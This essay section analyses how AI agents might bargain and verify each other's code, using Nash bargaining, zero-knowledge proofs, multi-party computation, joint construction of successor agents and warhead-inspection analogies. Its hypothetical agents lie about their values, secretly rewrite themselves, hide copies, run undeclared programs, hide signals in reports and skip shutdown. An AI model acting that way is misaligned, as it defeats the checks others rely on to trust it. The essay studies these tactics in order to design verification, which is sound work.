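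### What a lie about values is worth

The prisoner's dilemma has payoffs that both players know. When agents divide resources, each one's payoffs depend on its utility function, which it can lie about. In the first section, a thumbtack AI secretly valued paperclips half as much as thumbtacks, and gained about 8 points by hiding this from a paperclip AI. They had agreed to satisfy both equally. Economists more often use a rule that John Nash proposed in 1950, which chooses the deal that maximises

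(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

Here u₁ and u₂ are the two sides' scores from the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are their scores if they reach no deal.

Suppose again that the two AIs have 100 units of matter and both score 0 without a deal. If they make x paperclips and 100 − x thumbtacks, the paperclip AI scores x and the thumbtack AI really scores (100 − x) + x/2. The table shows what happens if the thumbtack AI tells the truth and if it lies.

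| What the thumbtack AI claims | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Paperclip AI's score | Thumbtack AI's real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paperclip is worth half a thumbtack (true) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| A paperclip is worth nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| A paperclip is as bad as a thumbtack is good | 25 | 75 | 25 | 87.5 |

Under Nash's bargaining rule, a thumbtack AI that is honest about also liking paperclips gets no thumbtacks, because paperclips satisfy it so easily. It gains 25 points by hiding that it likes paperclips, and more by pretending to hate them.

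The two agents could commit to their utility functions and prove in zero knowledge that the division follows Nash's rule. This proof would be valid in all three rows, since it takes the committed functions as given. Proving that both functions use the same scale wouldn't help either, because if an agent multiplies all its scores by ten, every product becomes ten times larger and the division stays the same.

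The agents could also require each function to assign a value of at least zero to the other agent's favourite item. A proof of this would prevent the lie in the last row, but not the one in the middle row.

The gain disappears completely only if the thumbtack AI has to prove that the committed function is the one its planner uses. An agent with the modular design described earlier could do this. But the proof shows only what the agent values now. Just before the negotiation, the thumbtack AI could rewrite itself so that it really doesn't value paperclips. Its proofs would then all be true, and it would still get the 50-50 division, which is worth 75 by its old values. An agent about to merge into a successor would hold its new values only briefly. The partner could insist on a commitment, if one exists, that the agent made before it had any reason to expect the negotiation.

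An agent can also lie about what happens without a deal. In the first section's war example, fighting is worth 50 to the paperclip AI and 30 to the thumbtack AI, and each values only its own item. Nash's rule then gives them 60 and 40. If the thumbtack AI claims that fighting is worth 40 to it, they get 55 and 45. Proofs about its utility function can't expose this lie, because the value of fighting also depends on its weapons.

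### Rules that make lying pointless

Another approach is to choose rules under which nobody gains by lying, which economists call *incentive-compatible* rules. With the hidden-rules scheme of Canetti and colleagues, described earlier, a designer can keep such rules secret and still prove that they have this property. Their main theorem is that the scheme works for any rules and any number of players, and that players have the same choices as they would if the rules were public. The scheme relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, and honest parties don't need much computing power.

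The scheme hides the designer's information, but each player still reports its own values to the designer. An agent that designs the rules therefore learns a lot about its partner while revealing little about itself, so two agents of equal standing would probably argue over which of them gets to be the designer.

Incentive-compatible rules also have a limit, however the agents run them. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each have a private value for an item, rules that make honesty their best strategy generally cannot bring about every worthwhile sale unless an outsider subsidises the trade or someone has to accept a bad deal.

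### Disclosure on conditions

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) avoids this limit by assuming that agents can prove their private information. An agent can withhold its information but can't lie about it. It can also choose to reveal it only to a partner that has made a suitable binding promise.

In their example, country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory, and they go to war if country 2 refuses. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak. Suppose it has a 70% chance of winning if strong and 30% if weak, and that war costs each side a tenth of the territory's value. Fighting is then worth 0.6 of the territory's value to country 2 if its army is strong and 0.2 if it is weak.

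Country 1 can offer 0.6, which either type would accept, or 0.2, which only a weak country 2 would accept. If country 1 thinks the chance that country 2 is strong is below two-thirds, it does better on average with the low offer. A strong country 2 refuses this offer and fights. On average, country 2 then gets 0.6, country 1 gets 0.2, and the war destroys the remaining 0.2.

Country 2 could let inspectors confirm its strength, but they would also find a weak point in its defences, which country 1 would then attack. A strong country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out and goes to war, because inspection would get it an offer of 0.6, which is only what it expects from fighting, and it would suffer the attack as well.

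Conditional disclosure solves this. Country 2 lets the inspectors in only if country 1 has bound itself to offer 0.7 to a strong country 2 and not to exploit the weak point. If country 2 is strong, each side then gets 0.1 more than it would from war.

Under DiGiovanni and Clifton's main theorem, such promises can support an outcome as an equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. The players must have some way to bring it about, and each player, whatever its secret, must expect at least as much as it could get if the others punished it without revealing their own secrets to it. The theorem assumes that the promises are binding, that the players start with the same beliefs about how likely each secret is, and that they share a trusted source of random numbers.

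The promises could easily become circular, with each agent waiting for the other to disclose first. In the main theorem, the agents avoid this by checking for particular promises, which is as fragile as Tennenholtz's exact copies. A second theorem therefore uses programs that simulate each other, like Oesterheld's. With a small probability ε, they disclose and cooperate unconditionally, and the shared random numbers make them all do so together. If u is the highest payoff in the game, no player can gain more than

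u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1)

by submitting a different program. With ε = 0.01, this is about 2% of u. The programs never learn how deep in the chain of simulations they are, because a program that knew could cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game.

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), the earlier version of the paper, considers what happens if country 2 can prove its strength without revealing its weak point. Country 2 can then disclose its strength safely without any promise from country 1. Zero-knowledge proofs make this kind of partial disclosure possible for facts about an agent's code.

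The proof prevents the war but does little to help the strong country, country 2. Country 1 now offers it exactly 0.6, the amount country 2 expected from fighting, and keeps everything saved by avoiding war. To get more, country 2 needs a promise from country 1 or has to make the offer itself. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases where one side would use what it learns to push the other down to the least that other side would accept. It finds that being able to disclose evidence can leave an agent worse off in some equilibria than having none.

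### What a refusal reveals

Once strong countries can easily prove their strength, country 1 can infer that a country offering no proof is weak. Economists call this *unravelling*. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of agent, which keep their agreements 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. A partner entrusts each agent with one unit of matter for every percentage point of reliability it expects from that agent.

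If no agent proves anything, each gets 60 units. The 100% agents can do better by proving their reliability. The remaining agents then average 50%, so the 80% agents want to prove theirs too. That lowers the average to 40%, so the 60% agents prove theirs. The 40% agents then do the same, leaving only the 20% agents silent, and everyone can infer that a silent agent is 20% reliable.

Zero-knowledge proofs can't hide an agent's refusal to give one. This is a problem for an agent that wants to hide the largest ransom it would refuse to pay. A rival can ask it to prove that it would refuse £1 million. Agents with high limits will want to prove this because doing so discourages threats, so declining to prove it suggests a lower limit. The rival can then ask about £500,000. An agent that declines all such requests on principle would look the same as one with something to hide.

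Silence is much weaker evidence if honest agents often have another reason for it. If dishonest agents can never produce the proof, Bayes' rule gives

odds of honesty after silence = odds before × P(silence | honest).

If 95% of honest agents can't produce the proof, perhaps because it takes too much computation, an agent's silence hardly changes the odds that it is honest. If only 5% can't, silence divides those odds by 20. For most claims about large neural networks, nobody can produce a proof yet, so refusing to give one is very weak evidence of dishonesty. As proofs become easier to produce, agents will find it harder to keep secrets by staying silent.

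Unravelling may also stop early if the partner has only a few options. Titova and Zhang (*Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, 2025) point out that a high-quality seller may not mind being confused with a slightly worse one if the buyer can only choose whether to buy. In their model, a seller can prove any true statement of the form "my quality is in this range", just as an agent can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a committed number is in a given range.

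*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives an example that carries over to mergers. Suppose an agent's reliability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a partner will merge with it if its expected reliability is at least ¾. If every agent above ½ proves only that its reliability is above ½, their average is ¾, so the partner merges with all of them. Even the most reliable agent gains nothing by proving more.

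In another equilibrium, the partner assumes the worst that each proof allows, so it treats "above ½" as ½ and refuses, and agents have to prove more. Secrecy is also harder to keep when the agents negotiate over the weight w in a merged utility function, because w can change slightly with every new piece of evidence.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

Agents can make some promises without proving anything about their code, because others can see whether the agents keep them. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study how such promises can make a conflict less harmful for everyone, no matter how the agents would have behaved in it.

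In one example, two countries dispute a newly ice-free seaway. Each can send its navy or just announce a claim. If both announce claims, each gets a payoff of 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they fight and each gets −10. Each country may hope to get 5, so they can't agree on a single fair outcome.

The two countries instead agree to play a "token" version first. Each secretly writes "navy" or "announce" on paper, and they reveal their choices together. They have promised to act on the result so that each original payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2 on average. For example, if only one country wrote "navy", a lottery decides which country takes the whole seaway, including the part in the other's territory, and the country that wrote "navy" has a two-in-three chance of winning. The winner gets 8 and the loser gets −1, so the expected payoffs are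 5 for the country that wrote "navy" and 2 for the other.

A payoff of 2 becomes 3.2, 0 becomes 2, and 5 stays the same. If the countries toss a coin between fighting and both announcing, war payoffs rise from −10 to −4. The paper's table gives −5.5 for this case, which doesn't fit its formula. Neither country is worse off under any result. Afterwards, each can see whether the other did what the lottery required.

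The result assumes that players ignore options that are always worse than another option, and that they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the scale of the payoffs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that a computer can quickly decide whether a token game of this kind would help. They also show that deciding whether some promise never to use certain actions would help everyone is NP-complete.

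Their strongest result concerns players that can credibly reveal what they would have done by default and make joint promises based on those defaults. Such players can improve any game that still has an inefficient outcome after they rule out the options that are always worse. An agent could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its committed code produces a particular default action, though the proof would still reveal that action.

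Something has to enforce these promises, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest courts or the fear of a bad reputation. These work for a promise about a seaway, but not if breaking the promise lets one agent destroy the other.

### Mediators, joint computation and arbitrators

A trusted mediator could avoid many of these difficulties. Both agents would show it their code, and it would announce a fair division. It could also judge vague claims that have no specification. But like the judge discussed earlier, it would see all their code, and both agents would have to trust it.

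*Secure multi-party computation* replaces the mediator with a protocol. The agents jointly compute a result from their secret inputs, and each learns only that result. Suppose the paperclip AI will accept no less than 50 units and the thumbtack AI no less than 30, and they want to know only whether a deal is possible. They work with remainders after division by 211. The paperclip AI splits 50 into two random-looking numbers, 150 and 111, whose sum, 261, leaves a remainder of 50. It keeps 150 and sends 111 to the thumbtack AI. The thumbtack AI splits 30 into 18 and 12, keeps 18 and sends 12 to the paperclip AI.

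The paperclip AI now holds 150 + 12 = 162, and the thumbtack AI holds 18 + 111 = 129. These add up to 291, which leaves a remainder of 80, the correct total, when divided by 211. If they revealed the total, each could subtract its own number and find the other's. So they exchange more messages to keep calculating with the split numbers, and reveal only whether the total is at most 100.

The protocol doesn't check that the inputs are true. In the Nash example, the agents could calculate the division without revealing their utility functions, but the thumbtack AI would still gain just as much by lying. The agents can require each input to match an earlier commitment, but then they need the proofs discussed above. An agent allowed to run the protocol repeatedly with different inputs can find its partner's minimum among 100 possibilities in seven runs. With only two parties, one may learn the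 result first and refuse to send the last message.

The agents could instead build an arbitrator, a program whose code both have read. It would examine their code inside a sealed computer that can output only a verdict. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a variant in which each agent puts a copy of itself in the computer. The copies inspect each other's full code and report only what the agents have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the computer deletes its contents.

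Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, the box doesn't require anyone to state the important claims exactly in advance, because a copy can look for anything it considers a risk. But both agents have to trust the hardware, and a capable copy might hide a signal in the permitted report. Each copy must also understand the other agent's code, which may be difficult if both agents are large neural networks.

### Threats

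An agent that can prove it will keep a promise can also prove that it will carry out a threat. The equilibria of Tennenholtz and of DiGiovanni and Clifton all depend on threats to punish anyone who deviates, and many of them are very unfair. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this section, suppose one agent proves that its committed code follows this rule:

if you always cooperate, I will defect 49% of the time; otherwise I will always defect.

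A partner that accepts gets 1.02 on average, while the first agent gets 2.49. Accepting is still slightly better for the partner, because it would get at most 1 by refusing. The first agent has used a sound proof to take nearly all the gains from cooperation.

This gives each agent a reason to prove its demands before the other does. If both make such demands at once, neither accepts the other's terms, and each gets 1. In a dispute over territory, the result could be war. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that agents also have to coordinate on which outcome to aim for, or be flexible about it, and that their devices don't do this for the agents.

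An agent can protect itself by proving that it rejects any deal that gives it less than a fair share, whatever the other side has proved. This discourages unfair demands from agents that haven't yet committed to one. But an agent that secretly gives in when the stakes are high enough, like the one in the first section, couldn't supply the proof.

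## What ties the proof to the system that will act?

An agent that proves it rejects unfair deals has proved something about the code inside a commitment. Its partner is worried about whatever controls the agent's weapons, factories and stores of matter, which may be something else. Suppose the paperclip AI commits to a program, proves that the program never attacks, and signs a treaty. The thumbtack AI could still be in danger for four reasons:

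- *Another program is in charge.* The paperclip AI may keep the peaceful program in a file and use a different one to make its decisions.
- *There are other copies or helpers.* The peaceful program may run exactly as promised on one machine while an undeclared copy of the old agent prepares an attack from another.
- *The program changes later.* An agent that can rewrite itself may be peaceful on the day of the proof and hostile a week afterwards.
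- *The attack has already begun.* Before the inspection, the agent may have launched a weapon that needs no further instructions. Its policy can then be perfectly peaceful, because it has nothing left to do.

### Building a new agent together

In a June 2017 forum exchange, one participant argued that when two agents meet, neither has any reason to believe the source code the other sends, because it can be faked. The participant added that more advanced agents would find it harder to prove their values to each other, and concluded, while admitting to putting it "too strongly", that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war.

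Another participant answered with joint construction, an idea that goes back to Dai's 2008 message and that Dai developed in later forum comments. The procedure has four steps:

1. The agents exchange proposals and counterproposals until they agree on how a new agent will make decisions.
2. They build the new agent in a place that both can watch, and each checks that the construction follows the design.
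3. They transfer all their resources to it.
4. They shut down.

Neither agent has to establish what code the other was running, because a lie about the old code does no harm if that code no longer controls anything.

Dai thought that two agents could also use this method to prove their source code to each other. Each would rebuild itself from scratch while the other watched.

When a sceptic asked for a model simple enough to program, Dai imagined a construction service for two agents in a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before. Each agent sends the service a program, and the service builds one machine for each distinct program it receives. An agent can then transfer its resources to a machine, which makes that agent's move. Suppose both agents send a program that cooperates if both have transferred their resources and defects otherwise. If both transfer, each gets 2. An agent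 that holds back faces a machine that defects and gets at most 1, so neither gains by holding back. But the model assumes that the service always builds exactly what it receives, and Dai acknowledged that he was simply assuming the necessary technology exists.

### Making each transfer safe

The third step seems to require trust, because one agent may have to go first. If the paperclip AI hands over everything and the thumbtack AI then keeps its own resources, the paperclip AI may have given up control for nothing. Dai's solution is to program the successor for each case:

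- If both parents transfer, it carries out the agreed deal.
- If only the paperclip AI transfers, it acts exactly as the paperclip AI would have acted.
- If only the thumbtack AI transfers, it acts exactly as the thumbtack AI would have acted.

In the earlier example, war is worth 50 to the paperclip AI and 30 to the thumbtack AI, and the deal gives them 60 and 40. If the paperclip AI transfers first and the thumbtack AI refuses, the successor fights for paperclips and still expects 50. The thumbtack AI expects 30 if it refuses and 40 if it transfers, so it transfers too.

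This is a problem if the paperclip AI has secrets. To act as the paperclip AI would have acted, the successor needs the paperclip AI's policy, which the thumbtack AI could learn by watching the construction. The successor could instead return the resources if the second transfer doesn't arrive by a deadline, but then the paperclip AI would have to keep running until the deadline, and the successor would have to be able to give everything back.

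Resources also take time to move, and an agent is vulnerable while its weapons are in transit. In the 2017 exchange, the participant who described the procedure suggested a gradual transfer. If each agent moves one unit at a time and waits for the other to match it, neither is ever more than one unit ahead. The objector replied that an agent could still fail to shut down. Even without resources, a surviving parent could be dangerous if it knew of a flaw in the successor that its partner had missed.

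The agents also have to be able to watch the same place. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away, so the thumbtack AI would probably have to send a delegate to inspect the work. It would then need a way to be sure nobody had tampered with the delegate.

### Is a new agent easier to check?

Joint construction depends on Dai's claim that a new AI is much easier to check than an existing one. Watching from the beginning does help, because an observer who sees a machine being assembled can account for every part, whereas a finished machine may contain a processor its owner doesn't mention. The builders can also choose a design that is easy to prove things about. If they train a network, they can generate the random numbers together, as described earlier, so that neither side can tamper with them.

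But the observers also have to trust the tools. In 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, could secretly add a backdoor to the programs it compiles. It could also add the same trick to new versions of itself, leaving no trace in the source code. Two agents could therefore read every line of their successor's code and still get a machine that does something else. Each could compile the code with its own tools and compare the results, but they would still need a trustworthy factory for the chips.

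Arms inspectors have a similar problem. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) points out that inspectors have to test an instrument before every inspection, even if both countries developed it together, because the country under inspection usually keeps it between visits and could tamper with it. Two agents would likewise have to guard their successor and its parts from the start of construction until the transfer was complete.

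Dai's comparison also involves two different tasks, finding out what code the existing AI runs and confirming that the new one will try to maximise the agreed utility function. If the new AI is a known planner with an explicit utility function, knowing its code does much to confirm this. If it is a neural network, both parent AIs could watch every step of its training and still not know what objective it will pursue. Someone in the 2017 exchange pointed out that human parents have at best a hazy idea of their children's goals. Dai is probably right that joint construction makes it easier to know which code is running, but for a trained network that may not be enough to confirm its objective.

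### Checking a machine that is already running

Agents that don't want to rebuild themselves could connect the proof directly to their resources. Suppose the paperclip AI's missiles have a lock that opens only for an order that comes with a proof that the committed policy produced it. Then a different program couldn't fire them. The two agents would have to build or inspect the lock together, but a lock that checks proofs is far simpler than an agent. At the speeds described earlier, a proof could take minutes, which is acceptable for rare decisions.

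The agent could still feed its committed policy false information. If the policy attacks only when the partner breaks the treaty, a forged report of a breach will produce an order to attack, along with a valid proof. The lock would also need to check that the observations came from sensors both sides trust.

*Hardware attestation* is a faster method, in which a chip produces evidence of the program it is running:

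1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signatures.
2. The chip loads a program into a protected part of its memory and computes a hash of it.
3. The verifier sends the chip a random number, so that the owner can't reuse an old answer.
4. The chip signs the hash together with the random number. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.

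The agent can keep its code secret by adding random data to it before loading it. The hash then works as a commitment, and the agent can prove facts about the code in zero knowledge. It needs to prove each fact only once, because the chip shows that this code is the code running.

But the verifier has to trust the manufacturer. A manufacturer that kept a copy of the key could use it to sign the hash of a peaceful program while the machine ran a hostile one. Someone with access to the chip may also be able to steal the key. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to steal keys from Intel processors. An agent that makes its own chips can't convince anyone this way, and two agents from different galaxies wouldn't have a manufacturer in common.

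Two agents could apply Dai's method to the chip instead of the whole agent. Both would watch the chip being made, and each would then load its own secret code. This would give them much of the benefit of joint construction without revealing the code, though a rival with physical control of the chip could still attack it.

### Tying an agent's identity to its tools

Even if the right program is running on the right chip, the agent may gain new abilities, because current AI agents can find and connect to new tools while they work. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* gives the example of an agent that has permission to write and test code and then gets a web browser from a plugin marketplace. An earlier system, BAID, ties an agent's identity to its program, but getting the browser doesn't change the program, so the agent's identity stays the same.

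*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* proposes a certificate that names the agent's model and contains a hash of its complete list of tools. Whenever the agent asks for access, the system hashes the agent's current tools and refuses access if the result doesn't match the certificate. A person or organisation has to authorise any change. The basic check takes 97 microseconds. Another version takes 13.8 milliseconds and lets an agent prove that it meets a condition without revealing its full list of tools, which might interest a competitor.

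The certificates also cover some helpers. An agent can issue a certificate to another agent, but the certificate can't grant more authority than the issuing agent has. In tests with groups of 5 to 20 agents, the system detected seven kinds of attack with no false alarms. Checking what a chain of agents has computed is harder. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* proves that if nobody can verify one agent in the middle of a chain, nobody can verify the results of the agents after it either.

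In this proposal, the hash for a tool with secret source code covers only a public description, such as the tool's name, version and interface, so its maker could change what the tool does without changing the hash. The proposal also assumes that no attacker controls the people and organisations at the top of the chain of certificates. Two agents with no authority above them could require both their signatures for every change, but each could then block the other's harmless improvements.

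### What warhead inspectors can prove

Arms control has a worked example of a zero-knowledge check on a physical object. Before a country gets credit for dismantling a nuclear warhead, inspectors want to confirm that the warhead is real, but the country won't reveal the design. The two sides could agree to check a few properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but the country would then know which fakes would pass. A more demanding test is to compare the object with a genuine warhead.

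Glaser and his co-authors explain their method with marbles. Alice wants to prove that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob checks nine pairs and finds that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals are equal, the bags hold the same number of marbles, unless Alice cheated on one pair and Bob happened to leave that pair unchecked.

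*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) replaced the marbles with neutron counts and tested the idea with calculations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) then tested it experimentally, with aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead. The team fired neutrons through the cubes at a row of seven tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The tubes have no electronics for either side to hack.

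Suppose a tube collects 1,200 bubbles when nothing blocks the beam and 700 when the genuine object is in the way. Before the inspection, the host secretly gives the tube 500 bubbles, and the inspector sees only the final total. If a part has been removed and the object lets more neutrons through, the total might be 1,300. A matching object adds about 700, which brings the total to 1,200, plus or minus random variation of about 35. The inspector could have generated that result without the inspection, using random numbers. The simulator argument in a cryptographic proof uses the same reasoning.

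A cheating host could prepare one set of tubes for the genuine object and another for a fake. The inspector therefore decides at random which set goes with which object, after the host has prepared them. With one genuine object and one fake, the host has a 1 in 2 chance of escaping each round and a 1 in 32 chance of escaping five. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. Philippe and colleagues also consider ten objects and a measurement that misses a mismatch 10% of the time. The host's chance of escaping one round is then at most

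0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

In the experiment, the matching object gave results that looked like chance. The test clearly detected a reversed pattern, an extra steel cube and a missing one. The result was less certain when an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, because a genuine object would give a result at least that unusual about 1.3% of the time. Philippe and colleagues suggest repeating the test or using a stricter one in such cases.

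The design stays hidden only if the objects match. If the host cheats, the pattern of bubbles reveals some of the host's secrets, which gives the host another reason not to cheat. But an honest host can also reveal secrets by accident. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories point out that a slightly misplaced object would reveal its edges. If the neutron beam failed to start, the tubes would show everything the host had put in them. The inspector also has to follow the rules, for instance by counting the bubbles and not measuring the radioactivity left in the tubes.

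The inspectors still have to trust, above all, that the warhead used for comparison is genuine. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (2015), Marleau and colleagues observe that matching objects could all be the same as an empty container. The inspectors therefore need at least one warhead they know is real, and they have to guard it between inspections. Glaser and his co-authors suggest taking one from a deployed missile. This is sensible because a country that filled its missiles with fakes would weaken its own defences.

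An agent could similarly prove that a thousand of its machines run the same peaceful program while a different program makes the real decisions on other machines. The partner can easily compare programs, because exact copies have the same hash, but it needs one that it knows the agent relies on. It could ask to pick machines at random and inspect them while they were doing work the agent needed done well, such as running its power supply or defending it from others. A program found this way would be better evidence than one the agent had prepared for inspection, though it still wouldn't show what the agent's other machines were doing.

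### Systems that nobody declared

A country could also present every warhead on its list for inspection while hiding others. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a system in which countries commit to data about their warheads and use zero-knowledge proofs to show they are complying with a treaty. The proofs keep the data secret, but they can't be used to check warheads that a country never recorded.

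An AI agent is much easier to hide than a warhead. A model with 13 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is 26 gigabytes and fits on a memory card. An agent can't prove that it has no other copies the way it proves facts about its code, because that claim has no short witness. But a copy can't act without hardware to run on, and hardware is easier to detect than a stored copy.

Researchers who study AI treaties have looked at how to find such hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests searching for hidden data centres with satellite and infrared images, supplier records and inspections of suspicious sites. It also suggests checking the design of declared data centres for hidden rooms, a practice borrowed from nuclear inspections. If a developer spread its work over many small sites, whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip might still expose it. *Mechanisms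 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) deals separately with locating hardware and checking what known hardware is doing, and considers whether highly capable AI would make such checks ineffective.

These methods would be less useful between two AI agents. An agent's copies share its goals, so they are unlikely to inform on it, and an agent that makes its own chips has no outside supplier with records to inspect. The partner might do better to track matter, energy and weapons than to look for copies. If the paperclip AI has handed over nearly everything it owns, a hidden copy has little to fight with. The copy could still know the passwords to what was handed over, so the successor would have to change them all. The partner would also need a good idea of how much the agent owned before the handover.

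### Changes after the proof and actions before it

An agent that can rewrite itself could follow a rule like the one described earlier, installing only versions that it has proved safe. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* gives another such rule for a toy setting. A program X may hand over to a successor Y only if the axioms of arithmetic prove that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. Suppose X can't lose in one step. Then no successor that X accepts can lose in one step, provided the axioms prove only true statements. X therefore can't lose in two steps, because the first would be the handover. Then no accepted successor can lose in two steps either, and so on for any number of steps. X can still accept copies and some modified versions of itself, so the rule isn't too strict to be useful in this setting.

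Such rules restrict only the changes the program itself makes. A repair robot or a hidden helper could still overwrite the agent's memory from outside. To prevent this, the partner would need some control over the hardware, for example through a jointly built chip that loads new code only with both agents' approval.

A proof about an agent's present or future code does not cover a weapon that the agent launched last year. Leskelä's concern about agents that tamper with their surroundings before an inspection applies here. The partner would need reliable records of what the agent had done. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* describes a log in which both parties sign each interaction and each entry contains a hash of the one before, so that nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. Such a log could settle a dispute about what two agents told each other, but it would not include something an agent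 did alone, before anyone was keeping records.

A merger helps a little, because the parents are also supposed to give the successor all their information. A successor that learns of the weapon can try to call it back, and usually has reason to, since it now owns whatever the weapon would destroy. But a parent that expects to gain from the attack can withhold information about the weapon, and its partner can't check that the information it transfers is complete.
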